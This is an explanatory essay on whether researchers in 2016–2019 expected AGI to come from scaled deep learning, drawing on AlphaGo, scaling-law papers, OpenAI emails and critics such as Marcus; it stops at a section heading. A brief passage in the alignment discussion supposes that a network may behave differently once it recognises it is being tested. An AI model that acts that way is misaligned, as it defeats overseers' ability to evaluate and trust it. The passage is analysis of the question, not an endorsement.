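# Expectations in 2016–2019 about whether AGI would come from deep learning

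## What was the disagreement about?

Between 2016 and 2019, AI researchers disagreed about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a human can. Some expected it to come from deep learning, the method behind most of the striking AI results of those years, once researchers applied it on a large enough scale. Others expected progress from deep learning to stall before it produced AGI, and thought the field would first have to find a different method. The question mattered to the small number of people working on AI safety because experiments on existing neural networks might teach them something about AGI if it was going to be a much bigger network, but might be a waste of time if it wasn't.

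### Deep learning, scaling and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent something, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each object the photograph might show. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this, often millions of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. "Deep" refers to the network's many layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. When there is no right answer to compare with, researchers can use reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

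Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives an example of the older alternative. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a diagnostic program as hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out anything the doctors knew but could not put into words. A neural network learns from examples instead, but it needs many of them and a lot of calculation, which people in the field call compute. Scaling means increasing the compute, the data and the size of the network while leaving the method largely unchanged.

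AGI never had one agreed definition. The journalist Karen Hao described it as a machine with the learning and reasoning powers of a human mind. Some people in AI safety preferred to define it by its consequences, and asked when AI would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could plausibly cause such a change while still being worse than people at some things, so researchers who disagreed about AGI sometimes had different kinds of system in mind.

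Alignment, finally, is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

### What AlphaGo did

The best-known AI result of 2016 came from AlphaGo, a program built by the London laboratory Google DeepMind to play the board game Go. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. The best earlier programs had reached only strong amateur level. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo surpassed them.

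They first trained a 13-layer "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. Given a position, the network assigned a probability to every legal move. On positions held out of training, its top choice matched the human expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best system from other groups. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

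The last network to be trained was a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on whole human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same final result, so the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and trained the network on those. This nearly closed the gap, with an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

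The networks supplied something like judgement. For looking ahead, AlphaGo relied on an older technique, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line at a time and keeps statistics on how each move has fared. At every step of a simulation the program follows the move with the highest value of $Q + u$, where $Q$ is the move's average result so far and $u$ is a bonus:

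$$u \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

$P$ is the probability that the policy network gave the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that the network rates highly therefore gets an early look, and the bonus fades with each visit. When a simulation arrives at a new position, the program evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate $v$, and a fast, crude move-picker plays the game out to the end for a result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program then mixes the two:

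$$V = (1-\lambda)v + \lambda z$$

AlphaGo worked best with $\lambda = 0.5$. At that setting, a position scores −0.4 if the value network rates it mildly favourable, at 0.2, but the quick playout ends in a loss. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

This design won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine. A larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. But Fan was far below the top players. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI specialist, compared the program to an inexperienced child prodigy and expected it to lose to Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players ever. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016.

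The match also shows what alignment means in an easy case. AlphaGo's search maximised the probability of winning and ignored the margin. Given an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by one and a half, it would choose the second, and commentators mistook some of the resulting moves for blunders. DeepMind wanted wins, so the program optimised what its developers intended. Nobody knows how to write down the objective that exactly for most of the work people would want from an AGI.

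### Why AlphaGo settled nothing

Someone who expected deep learning to lead to AGI could find plenty of support in these results. Without any search, the self-trained policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network of that kind had won 11%. Larger networks predicted expert moves more accurately, and small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. Human knowledge about Go seemed to matter surprisingly little to the prediction. When the team removed the extra input features and left only the raw board and the move history, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.7%.

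A sceptic could point to everything in the same paper that was not deep learning. *AlphaGo is born* (2016), an enthusiastic post on a Princeton blog from the day of the announcement, described the program as a simple combination of tree search, the previous state of the art, with the new deep learning techniques. People had designed the search, and it worked only because the program had the exact rules of Go and could simulate any line of play perfectly. Go also has a definite winner, which makes unlimited practice possible. Most intellectual work has neither exact rules nor a definite winner. The full combination also mattered, since AlphaGo with the mixed evaluation won at least 95% of its games against versions that lacked one part or another. The self-trained policy network was the stronger player on its own, but it guided the search less well than the network that imitated people. Silver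 and colleagues guessed that this was because humans consider a wider spread of promising moves.

DeepMind's later programs weakened part of the sceptics' case. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, and MuZero learned the rules it needed. All three still used tree search, and their most prominent results were still in board games. Whether they count as a success for deep learning depends on what one thought deep learning had to do unaided.

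### Hao's two theories

The most quoted short statement of the disagreement appeared just after the period, in a February 2020 MIT Technology Review article about OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory founded at the end of 2015. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), which drew on nearly three dozen interviews, described two prevailing theories of what reaching AGI would take. In one, all the necessary techniques already exist and only need to be scaled and assembled. In the other, deep learning won't be enough and the field needs an entirely new paradigm. Hao placed most researchers somewhere between the two and OpenAI almost entirely at the scale-and-assemble end. She wrote that most of OpenAI's breakthroughs came from putting dramatically more compute into ideas that other laboratories had developed.

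This is a reporter's summary of the argument as it looked in early 2020, a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, and people in 2016 did not necessarily divide along the same lines. The two theories are also not exact opposites, because "assemble" can include techniques other than deep learning. AlphaGo, for example, combined existing techniques, and one of the two main ones had nothing to do with neural networks. A researcher could have believed both that every necessary technique already existed and that deep learning alone would never produce AGI. Neither of Hao's theories quite describes that view, so anyone who wants to score the predictions later has to decide how to classify it.

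### Route, timing and alignment

Hao's theories are about how AGI would be developed. People often conflated that question with how soon AGI would arrive and whether anyone could align it, or at least study the alignment problem before AGI existed.

People could evidently agree on the route to AGI and still disagree about when it would arrive. OpenAI was the laboratory most committed to scaling, yet its employees' estimates of the date differed widely. They voted on it every year, and Hao reported that about half bet on AGI arriving within 15 years.

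Believing that AGI needs a new paradigm also doesn't have to mean expecting a long wait. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a much later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted $t$ years will probably last about $t$ more. The post counts nine years since the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and sixteen since deep learning took off. It gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within about three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. These figures fit a simple formula, in which the chance of still waiting after $x$ more years is $t/(t+x)$. For $t = 9$ and $x = 3$ that is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance has come. The rule is crude, since its only input is the age of the last breakthrough, and a new paradigm would presumably need some years of development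 before it amounted to AGI, but it is enough to show that doubting deep learning is different from thinking AGI is far away.

Alignment was the question that people most often treated as part of the question about the route to AGI.

A person could expect AGI to come from deep learning and also think that researchers could work on the alignment problem in advance. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and he saw the possibility of such AGI as a reason to start working on its alignment right away.

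A person could also expect AGI to come from deep learning and think this would be bad news, because they doubted that anyone would be able to align it. The reason for doubt is the training method. *AI 2027*, a scenario published years after this period, explains that a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training on data, so nobody can account for it by reading the system's code. Researchers have to watch what the system does and theorise about what is going on inside. A company can write down the goals and principles it would like a model to have and try to train them in, but it has no direct way to check whether it succeeded.

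An intermediate position accepts that deep learning could lead to AGI and that alignment is possible, but expects little from early experiments. Developers cannot learn how a network that recognises it is being tested would behave by studying one too weak to recognise this.

People who expected a new paradigm could be split in the same way. One might hope the new method would rest on an understood theory of reasoning, so that its builders could say what the system was pursuing and why. Another might think alignment research could wait because there was no method in sight to study.

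### The three groups

The people whose expectations matter most here fall roughly into three groups.

Scaling-focused researchers, who were based mainly at OpenAI, thought that existing methods with far more compute might well be enough to produce AGI. OpenAI's *Mission* page, written when the organisation had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, called AGI the most significant technology humans would ever create and committed the staff to building it safely. These researchers were less confident at first than in later years, however. On 19 February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had also co-written the AlphaGo paper, told Elon Musk in an email since published by OpenAI that "It is not the case that once we solve 'concepts,' we get AI." He added that other problems would remain.

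A second group of AI researchers expected that deep learning would not be enough to produce AGI. It included critics from outside the field's mainstream and some of the people who had first made deep learning work, and they disagreed about what was missing.

Agent-foundations researchers worked mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, on the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making. A shared worry about alignment brought them together. They feared that people would build a very capable system without understanding it well enough to control what it pursued. Someone could have this worry whatever route to AGI they expected, so membership of the group does not by itself show whether a researcher thought deep learning would lead to AGI.

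## Why did some researchers expect scaling to be enough?

At the start of 2016, even Sutskever didn't expect scaling to be enough. In his February email to Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and one of its funders, he also wrote, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He couldn't tell whether computers might also be too slow. He thought massive clusters were well worth having, but that they mattered less than the people who came up with the ideas.

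By the summer of 2017 he put much more weight on computing power. In a June email that OpenAI has since published, he estimated that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He wrote that in the past a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university group could keep up with Google. Several research groups had since removed this limit, and an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle now took about as long as a single-machine experiment. OpenAI's own evidence came from the video game Dota 2, where every experiment on a simplified one-against-one version used more than 1,000 processor cores and performance improved when the team added more.

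On 12 July he told Musk and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only lacked modern hardware. He mentioned that Google had recently used about a hundred times the usual compute to optimise the design of a classifier, replacing some of the ingenuity needed for a job that normally takes up a lot of researchers' time.

Yet in the same email he wrote that several key ideas were still missing. Nobody knew how to make a system curious, get it to look for underlying causes as a scientist does, or get it to build on what it had learned, for instance by learning to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He compared this to physicists, who he thought would quickly work out the universe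 if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

Sutskever argued that compute helps people discover new methods, which might be quite unlike the networks of 2017. This is a good argument for buying computers, but it isn't quite the scaling hypothesis, which is that known learning methods become generally intelligent given enough compute, data and network size.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

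Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in those years and now runs Anthropic, held a view closer to the scaling hypothesis. He wrote it up in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that under his hypothesis clever techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do, of which he thought he had listed seven.

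The first two factors on the list are the amount of raw compute and the quantity of data. The third is the quality of the data, above all its breadth. Amodei's example was GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, which learned from a narrow collection of stories (he remembered them as fan fiction) and didn't generalise well to other kinds of text. He said that changed only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. The fourth factor is how long training lasts.

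The fifth is an objective function that can keep scaling. An objective function is the score that training improves, and some stop being useful early. Once a network labels every photograph in a collection correctly, it has little more to learn from them. Amodei named two kinds of objective without this problem, predicting text and reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he explained why predicting text can keep teaching a network more. Suppose that in a story Mary puts something in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To predict the sentence about what Mary thinks, a network has to keep track of what she knows. Predicting other sentences requires arithmetic. Amodei saw "kind of no limit" to how much a network could learn this way.

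The last two factors, which Amodei described together as normalisation and conditioning, concern numerical stability. If each of 100 layers makes the numbers passing through it 10% larger, they end up almost 14,000 times too big, and if each makes them 10% smaller, they shrink almost to zero. In either case, gradient descent stops working well. Researchers deal with this by rescaling the numbers as they pass through the network, so that bigger networks can still be trained.

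The list includes no particular network design and no special mechanism for reasoning, which some people were then trying to develop separately from language models.

The date of Amodei's document is uncertain. He says he wrote it in 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Elsewhere in the 2026 interview he places the work on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may be thinking of when people inside OpenAI knew about the model, before its release. He also remembers Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", from March 2019, as coming a couple of years later, which fits 2017 better than mid-2018. The transcript doesn't link to a copy of the document, and it is unclear whether anyone has ever made it public. The list of seven factors therefore relies on Amodei's memory at least seven years later, and his company has since benefited greatly from the hypothesis.

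He traces this view to his work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, which he joined in 2014. His group's task was to build the best speech recognition system it could, with plenty of data and processors. He was new to the field and tried the obvious things, such as adding layers, training for longer, and using new data instead of repeating the old. The results improved very consistently. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until he met Sutskever, shortly before OpenAI started, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Over the next few years he saw the same pattern in Dota and in robotics.

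Many people thought robotics was a counterexample. Amodei answered that robotics had too little data, and that the pattern held within the available data. He may well have been right, but the answer is risky because someone who can always blame a failure on too little data never has to give up the hypothesis.

He told Patel in 2023 that GPT-1 had finally convinced him. After learning to predict text, it needed only a little more training to do quite different tasks, so he thought getting the language model right was "sort of halfway to everywhere".

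### Predictable learning curves

Baidu researchers also published the most careful early evidence for the pattern Amodei had noticed there. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how a network's error falls as its training set grows. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time.

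For each task they took one of the best existing networks and a large data set, shuffled the data, and cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, from about a thousandth of the data upwards. They then searched for the network size that did best on each subset, and tested every network on the same held-out examples. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

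Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ depends on the task and the network design, and $\beta$ is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. Earlier theory mostly predicted a $\beta$ of −0.5 or −1. The measured values usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, which means that improvement was regular but much more expensive than the theory implied. Halving the error requires $2^{-1/\beta}$ times as much data:

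| Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (theory) | 4 times as much |
| −0.35 (steepest usual value) | about 7 times |
| −0.128 (German–English translation) | about 225 times |
| −0.07 (shallowest usual value) | about 20,000 times |

The network has to grow along with the data. When Hestness and colleagues kept a translation network at a fixed size, its error at first fell faster, with an exponent of −0.36 or −0.30, but it was heading for a floor because the network would run out of capacity. They got the −0.128 curve by choosing the best network size for each amount of data. The best size grew more slowly than the data, so doubling the data required somewhat less than doubling the network.

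Their most useful finding for anyone who believed in the big blob was that a better network design lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. At the translation exponent, a design that cuts the error by 10% helps about as much as using 2.3 times as much data. On these results, that advantage is a one-off, and a laboratory with enough data and compute can match it.

Amodei doesn't seem to fully believe this. He told Patel in 2023 that an older type of network, such as an LSTM, would have a different slope because it can't use text from as far back as a transformer can. If he's right, network design mattered more than the title of his document suggests, and more than Hestness and colleagues could see in the networks they compared.

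The paper also made no claim about AGI. Its practical advice was about setting accuracy targets and deciding how much data to collect. The curves describe average error on examples much like the training data. With very little data a network can hardly do better than guessing, and with enough it reaches an error that more data can't reduce. A smooth curve also doesn't show which abilities a network will have at a given error. Amodei made the same point to Patel, saying that average error is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while an ability such as arithmetic can appear abruptly.

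Researchers in the field noticed the result. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) calls the power laws "strikingly consistent" and examines network size and the amount of data together. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that OpenAI's better-known scaling laws later gave very similar results for language at a much larger scale.

### How fast compute was growing

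Predictable returns to scale are only useful to someone who can afford the scale. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May of that year, suggested that the leading laboratories could. It compared fifteen well-known systems and found that the compute for the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. In the original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves, the doubling time was 3.5 months. The figures fit together:

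$$\log_2 300{,}000 \approx 18.2 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 18.2 \times 3.5 \text{ months} \approx 64 \text{ months} \approx 5.3 \text{ years}$$

OpenAI's current text gives 3.4 months, which makes it about 5.2 years. Either way compute grew by roughly a factor of ten every year. Over the same period, Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time would have produced a 12-fold increase. (The current text uses a two-year doubling and gets 7-fold.)

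OpenAI got these numbers in two ways. Where a paper gave enough detail, it counted the additions and multiplications in training. Where it didn't, OpenAI multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the processors did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about $10^{20}$ operations. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size hardly matter here, because even if the total growth were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between about 3.2 and 3.8 months. The choice of systems is a bigger worry, since fifteen famous results picked partly for using a lot of compute are not a random sample.

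Combining the analysis with the Baidu results gives an estimate of how much the growth in compute would reduce error. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of examples. If both grow as Hestness and colleagues found, ten times more compute would cut translation error by about 14 to 18%. A 300,000-fold increase would cut it by roughly 55 to 66%, as long as researchers could find enough data and the curve didn't flatten.

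The obvious objection was cost. Most of the growth in compute came from researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued in July 2018 that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. It pointed out that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so absolute limits were far away. But if compute grew tenfold a year and chips didn't get cheaper, spending that started at 5 million dollars would reach a trillion in 5.3 years.

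OpenAI also noted that compute was only one of three inputs to progress, along with data and better algorithms, and that its analysts chose it because it was the easiest to measure. They added that massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. An appendix listed important recent results that had used very little compute. One was the original transformer, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what the 300,000-fold figure implies for AlphaGo Zero. The later scaling of language models depended on this design, a new idea that took little compute to test.

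### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The best-known historical argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by one of the main figures in reinforcement learning. Sutton started from the falling price of computation. He argued that AI researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a program, and in the short run this does help. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to make good use of it. Sutton concluded that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run.

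He supported this with four cases. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features with neural networks.

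Sutton also argued that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex. He therefore wanted researchers to stop writing them into programs and to build only methods that let a program discover them.

People sometimes cite Sutton's essay for claims it doesn't support. The two methods he thought could scale without limit were search and learning, so his argument favours AlphaGo's combination of the two at least as much as a large neural network on its own. He didn't estimate how much computation AGI would need. His four cases all have fairly clear measures of success, and they show which approach won rather than how far it could go. Someone who expected a new paradigm could accept the whole essay and still think that nobody had yet found the right general method. Sutton's later views don't fit the way people use the essay either, since Patel,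 who interviewed him in 2025, describes him as far from convinced by large language models.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. The networks that label images so well are convolutional, meaning people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many times more computation. People also choose the network and the training procedure for each problem, and they put their knowledge into the data when they collect and label it.

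According to Brooks, neural networks badly needed some things that nobody had built into them. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. They also learn from a handful of examples where a network may need billions, which suggested to Brooks that something was missing from the method.

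The rest of his case was about the resources that large networks required. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest ones. Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Engineers could design special chips to save power, but those would tie the hardware to particular networks and require more human analysis. Brooks thought the real lesson of seventy years of AI was to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

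Sutton and Brooks disagreed less about convolution than it seems. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks have convolution and certain kinds of invariance built in, and he was right that they have much less built in than their predecessors. Brooks was also right that they still have a good deal. The slowing of Moore's law is a more serious problem for Sutton, because he gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. It is less of a problem for the trend OpenAI had measured, which came mostly from spending more and using more chips at once. Carey's objection applies to that trend instead. Brooks was right that the networks of 2019 had difficulty learning from a handful of examples, and Sutton's four cases don't show that more computation would fix it.

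Brooks also wrote that Sutton's attitude was common among newer entrants to the field, but that the idea of designing some structure into systems had been much more popular at a National Academy of Science workshop on deep learning the week before.

### How confident were they?

When Patel interviewed Amodei in 2023, he introduced him as one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. The surviving documents give a less clear picture. Many became public because of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. They are not a neutral sample, because OpenAI published some of the emails to defend itself, with passages blacked out. Much of the correspondence from 2015 and 2016 is about salaries, control and cheap computing from Microsoft.

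Sutskever made the boldest statement in a July 2017 email. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, and AI should have proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture and be consistently winning programming competitions. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected people to find that algorithm after another two to four years of experiments. On the fastest schedule, AGI would therefore arrive between 2023 and 2025. He thought the hardware could cost less than 10 billion dollars.

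So he was confident about the timing even though the same email listed ideas that nobody had yet. His shorter-range forecasts from that summer had mixed results. In June he predicted that OpenAI would master one-against-one Dota within a month, and its bot beat the world's best players in August, a few weeks late. In July he promised that by the end of August the company would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. It didn't, and nobody had completely solved robotics by 2020 either.

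Sutskever also expected to scale self-play rather than a language model, and in June 2017 he called it a key path to AGI. If agents compete with copies of themselves, their opponents are always exactly as good as they are, so they always have a reason to improve, and simple rules can lead to very complex strategies. In January 2018 Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI had a credible path in self-play. He said that deep learning at the time had a small number of identifiable limitations, and that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years. He was writing about fundraising to a donor who had just predicted that OpenAI would certainly fail, so he probably didn't understate the prospects.

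Brockman was much more cautious in public that June. Shortly before a congressional hearing on AGI, VentureBeat asked him whether existing methods could produce human-level intelligence. He didn't accept the framing of the question. He said everything OpenAI had made so far used simple ideas, but he didn't know if they were the right ones or whether they would break down. "We're in a bit of a fog," he added. This doesn't contradict the January email, which was about timing, but it suggests he didn't consider the question of method settled.

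Sutskever said in a talk in November 2018 that near-term AGI was a serious possibility. This was a strong claim that people should prepare for it, but a fairly weak prediction that it would happen. The following month Sam Altman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language. He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in the next year.

In the staff vote that Hao reported, half of the employees bet on AGI within 15 years, but this doesn't show that they were certain about the method either. They could have expected someone to find a new idea first, and employees mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond.

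Amodei's recollections suggest the same, though they are unclear in places. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he wasn't sure, and that it was "a 50/50 thing", although he considered it much more likely than anyone else did. He didn't say exactly what had a 50% chance of happening. The date is also odd, because in 2023 he said that his view had formed gradually between 2014 and 2017, and recalled being one of the few people who didn't expect language models to stop improving. He mentioned the 50% to contrast it with a much higher figure today, so he may have simplified the difference. Still, he didn't claim to have known all along, though as the founder of a company built on scaling he had more to gain from saying so.

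Early confidence therefore mostly did not extend to the method. By 2017 the leading people at OpenAI were confident that compute would matter enormously, and Sutskever and Brockman took seriously the chance of AGI within a decade. They were much less sure that existing methods would be enough, and their favourite candidate was competitive self-play until at least early 2018. Amodei's document is the most likely place to find a firmer commitment to known methods, but without a copy there's no way to tell how firmly he put it.

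## Why did other AI researchers expect deep learning to fall short?

Sutskever and Brockman thought some ideas might still be missing, but they expected large experiments to reveal them. Other researchers had definite views about what was missing and doubted that bigger networks would provide it. They complained mainly that neural networks needed too many examples, learned correlations rather than causes, and failed on problems that differed much from their training data. Hardly any of them wanted to abandon neural networks, so the argument was mostly about what to add.

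### Learning from a few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that people and networks learn differently even when they end up equally accurate. A person can learn to recognise a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet after seeing it once, whereas the standard data set for training networks to read handwritten digits has 6,000 examples of each digit.

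"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2016) used the Atari game Frostbite as its main example of how slowly deep networks learned compared with people. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to reach it before time runs out. DeepMind trained a network called the DQN to play it from the pixels and the score alone. After about 924 hours of play, the DQN got less than 10% of the score of a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score but also learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, when random play scores about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

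A person who knows Frostbite can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, but the DQN would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues thought people could do this because they build a model of how the game works and can use it for different goals. They thought machines would need the same ability, along with a basic grasp of physical objects and people's goals, and a way of building new concepts from familiar parts.

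A reviewer objected that comparing the DQN with a human player was unfair, since the human has years of experience with other things and the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point. They left open whether designers would build prior knowledge into future networks or the networks would learn it from earlier tasks. So a network that first trained on a huge amount of other material, and then picked up new tasks quickly, wouldn't contradict their argument. They still expected future systems to use neural networks, though very different ones from those of 2016.

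The gap in learning speed has since narrowed. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues described a system whose median score across 26 games was slightly above the human level after two hours of play, though it still scored far below the professional at Frostbite. The system learned a model of each game and planned with it, so its success also partly supports what Lake and colleagues recommended. Their point about new goals has held up less well, since people now give language models new goals in a sentence, without retraining them.

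### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had been making a related criticism since the 1990s. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but when he gave them 15 they answered 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to leave the last output off, which turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14). A person would probably guess that the rule was to copy the input, and would apply it to odd numbers too.

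In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) argued that much larger networks still did badly on cases outside the range of their training examples, though they did well on cases that fell between those examples. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%. A network that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

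Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. His argument therefore depends on how many important cases the training data can cover. When he was writing, most networks learned a single task from a narrow set of examples, and OpenAI hadn't yet trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. Broad data doesn't necessarily teach a network to go beyond its examples, but the network has to do so less often.

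He listed ten limits of deep learning. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the networks of 2018 and doesn't rule out later improvement. But he also predicted that AGI would need other kinds of technique. The verdicts below are as of late 2026, and some are a matter of judgement.

| Limit | Marcus's example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Learning the invented word "schmister" from a definition | Failed for new words in a prompt; survives for training, which uses far more text than anyone could read |
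| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | The Breakout paddle | Survives in changed form: one model now does many tasks, but its ability is uneven |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Sentences with clauses inside them | Failed as a forecast of performance, since models write deeply nested code |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Working out a character's intentions from dialogue | Mostly failed |
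| Isn't transparent | Millions of weights with no readable labels | Survives |
| Doesn't combine well with prior knowledge | If you stick a pin into a carrot, which one gets the hole? | Failed on the example, though models got the knowledge from text |
| Can't inherently separate cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary | Depends on what "inherently" means |
| Presumes a stable world | Google's failed forecasts of flu | Survives in changed form: models need new data or access to current information |
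| Gives answers that can't be fully trusted | Stop signs that a network took for speed limit signs | Survives |
| Is difficult to engineer with | No guarantees for unfamiliar data | The lack of guarantees survives; "difficult" was never testable |

The predictions that proved wrong were mostly about what networks could do with language and common sense. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions like whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He took such questions as a sign that AGI would also need entirely different tools. Ordinary chatbots now answer them easily.

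One of the harder tests he proposed was a challenge from the Allen Institute for AI to build a program that could pass an American eighth-grade science exam. The best entry in 2016 scored about 59%. In 2019, within two years of his proposal, Clark and colleagues at the institute reported that their program Aristo, which relied heavily on new language models, had scored more than 90%, although only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

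The limits that remain are mostly that neural networks aren't fully reliable and that it's hard to understand why they behave as they do. Both matter a great deal for alignment, but they are weaker arguments that deep learning won't lead to AGI, because a system can be opaque and occasionally wrong and still do most intellectual work.

Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and wanted to combine it with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables, as an equation does. Many current AI systems write and run ordinary computer programs while they work on an answer. This loosely fits his recommendation, and he could claim some credit for it. But the network writes the programs, and researchers mostly didn't get there by designing the rules for reasoning that he had in mind. He has not accepted language models as an answer to his criticisms, and said so soon after GPT-3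 came out.

### Causes and correlations

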